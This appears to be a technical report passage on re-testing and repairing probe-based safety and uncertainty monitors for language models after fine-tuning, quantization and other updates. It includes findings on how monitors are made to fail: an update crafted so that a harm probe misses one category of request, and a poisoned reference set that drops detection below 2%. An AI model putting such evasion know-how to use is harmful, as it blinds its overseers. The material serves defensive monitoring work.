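The AUROC ranges are for the best label-free repair after each of three fine-tuning updates. As a control, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts. Both made the probes much worse, so the recovery depended on matching each new state with the corresponding old one. Duan's sequence of repairs also included score calibration, a small classifier trained on a few labels, and full retraining. Because realignment was always enough, the experiment doesn't show how well a repair using a few labels would have worked.

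*Fighting the drift*, as Shire and Kim summarise it, had more mixed results. Realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refit probes, but the realigned probe sometimes did worse than the refit probe, or even the frozen one.

### Why realignment can succeed and still miss the threshold

Shire and Kim fitted both kinds of map on their stored harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. They counted a unit as off target if its false-alarm rate missed the 1% target by more than a factor of 1.5.

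| Set of updates | Off target with ridge | Off target with Procrustes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

This doesn't contradict Duan's result, because the two studies repaired different damage and judged the repair differently. Duan started with probes whose AUROC had fallen and tested whether it recovered. In Shire and Kim's cells, AUROC had barely changed, so the ranking didn't need repair, and realignment left it intact in every case. The scores had instead shifted relative to the threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure.

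A ridge map can itself create an error of this kind, because regression predictions vary less than the quantity they predict. Suppose the new hidden states predict a correct answer's old score with a correlation of 0.9. The predicted scores then have a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%. Shrinking all the scores towards one point doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays the same. A Procrustes map avoids this problem because it preserves lengths.

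The evidence that shrinkage explains the misses is mixed. Averaged over layers, Procrustes brought the false-alarm rate closer to its target than ridge did in six of seven updates with weakly regularised probes, but in only two of seven with the probes that Shire and Kim selected. Ridge maps fitted on a larger set of texts that included harmful prompts weren't clearly worse than no repair in any of the seven updates, so the choice of fitting texts probably matters too.

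An operator who realigns a probe should then reset the threshold using the realigned scores. The examples used to set the threshold should differ from the texts used to fit the map, since a ridge map reproduces the texts it was fitted on more closely than new ones.

Realignment may work better after some updates than others. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It found that the coordinates drifted reversibly, while the overall geometry and the information a linear classifier could read survived. But the local arrangement of neighbouring examples changed irreversibly, and a linear map can't repair that.

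Even a perfect map would leave an error probe predicting the old model's mistakes, because it would give the probe exactly the hidden states that the old model would have had on the same text. In the earlier example of the probe that flags arithmetic questions, realignment would leave the AUROC at 0.40. Duan's monitors recovered fully, but they detect properties of the prompt, which an update doesn't change, so their recovery is probably an upper limit for error probes.

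### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Instead of correcting hidden states after each update, Bakker and Louizos train the probe on a description that should change less. They choose a fixed set of anchor examples a₁ … a_k and describe an input x by its angle to each of them:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

The vector g(x) joins the hidden states from every layer at the position that the monitor reads. The operator therefore doesn't have to choose a layer for a probe trained on r₁ … r_k, and the probe can take input from any model, whatever the length of its hidden states. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model once and stores the results, which requires no labels. Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety.

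Their main test is much harder than an ordinary update, because it moves a probe to a different model altogether. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the target models. For the last column, they chose the source probe by how well it worked on other labelled models, using no labels from the target.

| What the probe predicts | Standard probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
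| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the model's own solution will be correct (MATH-500) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Which of two options is correct (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Which of two options is correct (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether a response is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a response is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

Only the first row concerns an uncertainty monitor in the strict sense. Using the first 128 tokens of a solution, a probe from another model predicted the outcome as well as a standard probe trained on the target model. This is the most encouraging result so far for reusing an error probe without new labels.

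The same monitor was close to guessing on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.79. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions, every transferred probe was near chance on Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate target model. In both cases the model still contained the information the probes were meant to detect. An operator can't detect such a failure without grading some answers.

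To test ordinary updates, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and 7B on refusal data, using LoRA and QLoRA. Their multi-layer anchor probes lost less AUROC than standard probes or single-layer anchor probes did. These were safety probes, so the result doesn't show that an error probe would gain as much.

An anchor probe relies on angles, which stay the same when all the hidden states are rotated or multiplied by a common factor but can change when the same vector is added to each. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at 90°, but after adding (1, 1) to both, the angle between them is about 37°. Updates often add a shift that all inputs share, so the probe's scores can still move past an old threshold. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses in detection at a 10% false-alarm rate than AUROC suggested. An anchor probe therefore needs a new threshold after an update, just as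 a standard probe does.

The anchors don't have to match exactly across models. In the safety tests, AUROC changed by at most 0.027 when each model's anchor was its own response to a shared prompt instead of the prompt's last token. How well the anchors cover the monitored examples seems to matter more. Transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat was weak, and the Toxic-chat examples were further from their nearest anchors.

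An operator has to adopt this design before the update. A standard probe has weights for hidden-state features, not for angles, so to convert it the operator must train a new probe on the old model and its graded answers.

### Retraining the probe

Retraining a monitor repeats the original training procedure, including the choice of layer, on the new model's answers. It is the only repair here that can update an error probe to reflect which questions the new model gets wrong. Duan's retrained safety probes recovered nearly all the AUROC that the frozen ones had lost, but the error probes that Hu, Zhang and colleagues retrained after fine-tuning got worse on one of their three datasets. Retraining can't recover information that the hidden states no longer hold or make a probe predict errors that look just like correct answers.

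Most of the work in repairing a monitor is grading answers. Srey and colleagues suggest a way to start with less grading. They trained probes on existing benchmarks and tested them on open-ended factual answers. These probes were competitive with ones trained on a small number of labels from the target task, and with methods that sample several answers. Benchmarks come with reference answers, so a team can grade a new model's responses automatically, train an initial probe on them, and retrain it as graded answers from real use accumulate. Srey and colleagues also found that raw hidden states were hard to beat on familiar questions, but compressed features held up better when the questions changed, as they do when a benchmark-trained probe is used on real questions.

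A retrained probe has a new score scale, so the old threshold no longer applies. The operator has to set a new threshold and calibrate the probabilities on graded answers that the probe didn't see during training. The probe would separate right answers from wrong ones better on its training answers than on new ones, which would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

### The reference set for an uncertainty monitor

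As with the estimated-rate check, the reference set must contain the new model's correct answers, which the operator identifies by fresh grading. Mistakes in that grading affect the threshold more than their number suggests, because wrong answers tend to have the highest scores in the set. The following figures come from the worked example, with a threshold re-set to flag 1% of the answers marked correct:

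| Share of "correct" answers that are really wrong | New threshold | True false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 2% | 2.60 | 0.5% | 27% |
| 29% | 3.82 | 0.01% | 3% |

The last row corresponds to reusing the old grades after the update from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which turned 29% of the correct MMLU-Pro answers wrong. Re-setting the threshold with those grades would leave the monitor flagging almost nothing, even though the measured false-alarm rate would be exactly on target. It is therefore worth checking by hand the answers that a judge model has marked correct but the monitor scores highest. With 1,000 reference answers and a 1% target, the threshold depends on the twenty or thirty highest-scoring of these answers.

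Operators must also protect the reference set from tampering. In Shire and Kim's tests, detection fell below 2% when ten of the 1,000 references were high-scoring harmful prompts.

### Why unlabelled scores are not enough

According to Shire and Kim's summary, *Rankings survive, scales drift* shows that an operator can't, in general, avoid grading by looking only at how the distribution of scores has changed. For any formula the operator derives from ungraded scores, some update will make its probabilities wrong.

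Consider a monitor that gives each answer either a high or a low alarm score. Before the update, 300 of 1,000 answers have a high score and half of those are wrong. Of the 700 with a low score, 10% are wrong, so the model's overall error rate is 22%. After the update, only 200 answers have a high score. Here are two ways in which that could happen:

| | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
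| Answers with a high score | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong among them | 100 (50%) | 140 (70%) |
| Answers with a low score | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong among them | 80 (10%) | 120 (15%) |
| Overall error rate | 18% | 26% |

In the first case, the model makes fewer mistakes and the old probabilities are still right. In the second, it makes more mistakes, but the update has also lowered the scores, so the old probabilities are too low. The unlabelled scores are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only those scores must assign the same probability to a high score in both, and will be wrong in at least one. Collecting more unlabelled answers doesn't help, because the two cases would still look the same.

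An operator who is willing to assume that the update shifted every score by the same amount can re-centre the scores on unlabelled inputs, as *Rankings survive, scales drift* does. In the worked example, however, the average score also depends on the error rate, because wrong answers score 2 points higher than correct ones. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, re-centring raises every score by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 too much, and false alarms rise from 1% to 1.3%. If it falls from 40% to 10%, the excess is 0.6 and false alarms rise to 4.2%. Re-centring is therefore a reasonable stopgap after an update that barely changes accuracy, but the operator needs graded answers to know how much accuracy has changed.

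Grading a small sample to estimate the overall error rate would distinguish the two cases in the table, but not every possible pair. An update could leave 18% of answers wrong and still change how the errors divide between score levels, for example to 120 with high scores and 60 with low scores. To detect that change, the operator has to grade answers at both levels.

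## Deciding how much to re-test after each update

A monitor needs at least a short re-test after every update, because no published method can show in advance that it will keep working. About 250 freshly graded answers are enough to find a large failure. With 1,250, an operator can reliably detect a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. Detecting smaller changes requires more answers, or a comparison of results on the same questions before and after the update.

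### What 1,250 graded answers can show

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 1,250 graded answers include 1,000 correct ones. With a 1% false-alarm target, the monitor should flag about 10 of these, and in 95% of such tests the count falls between roughly 4 and 17. A count of 15 is therefore weak evidence of a change. The count would exceed 17 about 70% of the time if the true false-alarm rate had doubled, and almost always if it had tripled.

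Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for security classifiers that works equally well here. To measure a false-alarm rate p to within a fraction r of its value, the operator needs

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

harmless examples, or correct answers for an uncertainty monitor. At 80% accuracy, dividing by 0.8 gives the number of answers to grade:

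| False-alarm target | Measured to within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 200 | 800 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 80,000 | 500,000 |

Very small samples can't support a threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, one benchmark supplied only 23 independent harmless examples for calibration. That was too few to set a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm rate, because the true rate could be as high as 12% even if none of the 23 raised an alarm. The study therefore did not count a measured rate of zero as a success.

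For AUROC, a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error. With A as the AUROC, n_w wrong answers and n_c correct ones,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_w − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n_c − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n_w n_c)

An AUROC of 0.85 measured on 250 wrong and 1,000 correct answers has a standard error of 0.016. Doubling the number of wrong answers cuts the standard error to 0.012, while doubling the number of correct ones barely changes it. More accurate models therefore need more test answers to reach the same precision. At 95% accuracy, 1,250 answers include only about 62 wrong ones, and the standard error is 0.031. Collecting 250 wrong answers would take 5,000 answers in total.

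An operator can find the same number of errors while grading fewer answers by adding harder questions. But correct answers to hard questions probably get higher alarm scores than correct answers to ordinary ones, so the operator should measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary questions only.

### Using the same questions for both models

Suppose an update lowers AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80, and the operator tests each model on a separate set of 1,250 answers. The difference has a standard error of about 0.024, so a significance test at the usual 95% level would detect the fall only a little over half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the operator would need about 2,200 answers from each model.

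Using the same questions reduces the noise, because a question that happens to be easy for the monitor is often easy on both models. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂

At ρ = 0.5, about 1,100 questions give the same precision as 2,200 would with no correlation. The correlation depends on how much the update changes. It should be high for a harm probe, since the prompts and their labels stay the same. It will be lower for an uncertainty monitor if many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Comparing the frozen and refit probes on the new model's answers avoids that problem.

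Pairing helps with false alarms too. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions correctly, and the monitor flags 10 of the old answers and 20 of the new ones. That difference could easily be chance if the models had answered separate sets of questions. Because the questions are the same, the operator can look only at the alarms that changed. If 12 appeared and 2 disappeared, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time.

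This shows that the rate rose, but the new rate is still uncertain. Twenty alarms in 1,000 answers are consistent with a true rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%.

### A short test first

Many failures are large enough to find with far fewer answers. At 80% accuracy, a model gets 200 of 250 graded answers right and 50 wrong. The monitor in the worked example, with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 37% detection rate, should flag about 2 of the correct answers and 18 or 19 of the wrong ones. The operator could move on to a full test if the monitor flags 6 or more of the correct answers, or 11 or fewer of the wrong ones.

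If nothing has changed, this rule still triggers a full test about 4% of the time. It would catch either shift in the worked example, where every score rose or fell by 0.8, about 98% of the time. The wrong answers matter most for detecting the downward shift, because a monitor that should flag 2 of 200 correct answers will often flag none by chance even when nothing has shifted.

The short test would miss moderate damage, such as a doubled false-alarm rate, nearly four times in five. Its standard error is 0.035 for an AUROC of 0.85. It suits updates that rarely do harm, and it can give early warning before a longer test.

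The operator should run either test at the threshold in use. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false-alarm rates of 11 frozen harm probes at least doubled or halved at a 1% target, but five of those rates changed by less than a factor of two at a 5% target. A good AUROC is not a substitute for testing at the threshold in use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

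### What multiplies the cost

Grading is usually the main expense. The number of answers to grade grows with the number of languages, subjects and releases, but not with the number of error monitors or layers, because they can all use the same grades. A team that supports five languages and receives six updates a year would grade 37,500 answers a year if it ran the full test every time, which would take 625 hours at a minute each. If it started with the short test and only two of the six updates needed the other 1,000 answers per language, the total would fall to 17,500 answers.

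Splitting one set of 1,250 answers among five languages would save money, but each language would have only 200 correct answers and two expected false alarms. A team that can't afford more answers could pool the languages to measure the 1% false-alarm rate and use the short test's limits to look for large failures in each language.

Extra monitors increase the risk of a false finding. Testing four monitors in five languages involves 20 comparisons. At a 5% significance level, about one of those comparisons will appear to show a change even if the update did nothing. A simple check is to repeat any comparison that appears to show a change, using new questions.

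An overall test can also miss damage confined to one subject. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who supplies the update and wants a harm probe to miss one category of request. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs. In those runs, detection in that category fell by at least 10 percentage points, but neither the AUROC criteria nor the estimated-rate check flagged the drop. Testing each category separately, on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts, revealed every successful attack. Shire and Kim designed this check after scoring the attacks, so its performance against new ones is unknown. An uncertainty monitor could also get worse at detecting wrong answers in one subject without any attacker, and testing it on fifty wrong answers from each important subject would reveal a large drop.

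A monitor that scores each claim separately is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long answer. With a 1% false-alarm rate per claim, an answer with 20 correct claims has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the claims are independent. If a single alarm is enough to hold an answer back, the operator should count alarms per answer. In practice, claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand claims from 50 answers provide much less information than a thousand claims from separate answers.

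### Predicting which monitors will fail

Duan tested whether an operator can predict the damage before running the updated model. The predictor was trained on earlier updates with known results. Its inputs are the kind of update, the monitor, the layer, the frozen probe's original performance, and measurements of the original hidden states, such as the distance between the two classes. Duan compared it with lookup tables, which predict the average change seen in similar past cases.

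The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. Each row shows the result when one kind of case is left out of the training data.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
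| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had required a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved it in three. When only 30% of the probes could be re-tested, ranking them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than the alternatives did. The gain was smallest on an unseen model, where the predictor had only one other model to learn from.

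The predictor can't replace re-testing. Its average error in a comparison of input features was about 0.024, half the drop that Duan counts as large. It also predicts changes in AUROC, which provide little information about the threshold. Across Shire and Kim's first 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the correlation between the fall in AUROC and the change in the false-alarm rate was 0.37, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.67. The predictor's inputs also don't include the number of training steps, although Shire and Kim's safety adapters did about twice as much damage after 25 steps as after 100.

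Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". For uncertainty monitors, even triage may save little work, because once a team has graded the new model's answers, testing another probe or layer takes almost no extra work. A predictor would be more useful if it could identify which languages or subjects to grade first, but Duan didn't test that, and none of the four monitors predicts wrong answers.

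### A minimum check for each kind of update

The table uses a short test of 250 graded answers and a full test of 1,250. The full test measures the frozen probe's AUROC, both rates at the old threshold and the Brier score. It also includes a refit probe trained on a few hundred further answers. A same-text comparison needs no grading, because it runs finished answers through the old and updated models and compares the monitor's scores. The choice of checks is a judgement based on the evidence in the last two columns, and no standards body has set them.

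| Update | Minimum check | Evidence from uncertainty monitors | Evidence from harm and privacy probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit quantization | Same-text comparison and short test | AUROC of token probabilities fell by at most 0.004 in Qwen3 | Frozen probes rarely lost 0.05 of AUROC |
| 4-bit quantization | The same, after regrading changed answers | About one in six multiple-choice answers changed | Frozen probes rarely lost 0.05 of AUROC; old thresholds untested |
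| New chat template or thinking mode | Full test | Template raised ECE by 0.027 on average; thinking changed ECE and AUROC much more | None that separates the format from the weights |
| Adapter or other fine-tuning, including QLoRA | Full test | Most output signals improved; refit probes got worse on one of three datasets | 43% of frozen-probe tests with LoRA lost at least 0.05 of AUROC |
| Base model to instruct model | Full test, with a new threshold likely | ECE rose by 0.131 on average | False alarms at least doubled in eight of nine tests |
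| Later preference or reinforcement-learning stage | Full test | Average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98 in one run | False-alarm rate changed by at most 22% in four tests |
| New release of an instruct model | Full test, with all changed answers regraded | 29% of correct answers turned wrong in one Llama update | False alarms rose to 2.3 times their old rate in one update and fell to 6% of it in another |
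| Distillation | Full test, with a new probe likely | No test of a frozen error probe | AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 in the tests by Tsatsos; false alarms rose |

For frozen hidden-state monitors, the rows for quantization, fine-tuning and distillation are based mainly on studies of harm and privacy probes, so an operator who uses such a monitor to detect errors should treat the short test for quantization as provisional. After two or three quantized releases, the team will have its own results to replace it.

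A monitor that passes each comparison with the previous release may still drift far from its original performance over several small updates, so the operator should also compare every new release with the first validated results. If developers have used a probe's output as a training target, the operator needs a check that was not used in the training.

### Hosted models

Many deployers use a model through a provider's interface and can't see its hidden states. Some can't see log-probabilities either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users and automated systems downstream generally see only the generated text. Without either signal, a deployer's main options are to ask the model for its confidence, compare several sampled answers, or have a separate open model read the answer.

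Stated confidence needs the least computation but transfers poorly to new questions. In tests by Xi and colleagues, its ECE more than doubled on new question sets. Repeated sampling needs more computation. At ten samples per question, a full test requires 12,500 generated answers, although the operator only has to grade 1,250. A separate reader model stays the same when the provider updates the main model, but its threshold can still become unsuitable.

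The operator can measure AUROC, false alarms and detections for all three in the usual way, but can't refit a probe on the hosted model or run the same-text comparison on its hidden states. If performance falls, the operator has no direct way to find out whether the model's internal signal has weakened or only the text has become less informative.

The provider may also change the model without notice. If the provider offers a dated version that stays fixed, the operator can use it and choose when to test the next one. Otherwise, the operator can detect changes by regularly sending a small set of fixed questions. Suppose the operator sends the same 200 short questions every day, and about 6 answers normally differ from the stored ones because of randomness in the service. An alert set at 15 changed answers would go off by chance about once in two years. An update that changed one answer in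 six, as 4-bit quantization did in the multiple-choice tests, would change about 33 answers and trigger the alert on the next daily run.

This check needs no grading, but it detects only changes in the answers. An update could leave short answers unchanged and still alter the model's stated confidence, so the operator should store and compare that too.

### What developers say about maintaining probes

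Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes now deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, the company's main language model. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security.

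Their data show the scale of testing a large developer can manage. They list 8,283 short prompts of ordinary traffic for validation and 33,132 for testing. By Berlin's rule, a test set of that size measures a false-alarm rate of 0.7% to within about 13% of its value. They list far fewer attacks, with 483 short prompts for validation and 918 for testing.

The paper concentrates on changes in the inputs, such as longer prompts and multi-turn conversations, and its main text gives no procedure for re-testing the probes when Gemini itself changes. Some of its results still matter for maintenance. Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and that expense would recur with every refit. A better probe design trained only on short prompts had nearly the same weighted error, 2.53% compared with 2.38%.

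The selected probe can also pass its uncertain cases to a language model, about 8% of them at the best setting. This gives the operator a warning sign without extra testing, because a shift in the probe's scores usually changes the share of cases passed on. A change in traffic can also change that share, so an unusual share is a reason to run a test but can't replace one.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, describes fitting a new conversion from raw scores to a fixed scale for every release of a security classifier. On that scale, 0.3 always means a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.5 means 0.1%, so other systems can keep their thresholds when the classifier changes. Berlin tested the conversion on credit-card fraud, fitting it to 59,706 harmless transactions. On new transactions, the false-alarm rate was within 2.3% of its target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

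An uncertainty monitor could use the same kind of scale, but only with enough graded answers. With 1,000 correct answers, the 0.1% point would depend on a single answer. The scale also doesn't measure how many errors the monitor catches, which Berlin assesses separately for each release.

### Rules for medical devices

Medical regulation comes closest to a formal requirement to re-validate after a change. In the United States, a manufacturer can file a predetermined change control plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law firm Knobbe Martens says the plan states which changes the manufacturer will make to an AI-enabled device and how it will assess them. Changes to an approved device generally require a supplementary application, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan doesn't, provided the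 device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for such changes.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives detailed recommendations, which are not legally binding. They concern the device as a whole, so they would matter for an uncertainty monitor only if it were part of a device.

Hosted models are harder to fit into this system because the device maker doesn't control the updates. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the summary in Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, monitoring after release may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own. The discussion paper also suggests that foundation model developers could give the FDA confidential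 information for device makers to refer to in their applications, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and these ideas are not yet requirements.

Operators outside medicine can also set their acceptance criteria before an update arrives, so that they aren't tempted to excuse a bad result. The criteria have to suit the sample size. Suppose a team accepts an update only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is below 2%. With 1,000 correct answers, that allows at most 11 alarms, and a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would fail about 30% of the time. The team should decide in advance how many more answers it will grade after a narrow failure, and keep the old model in service until those are graded.
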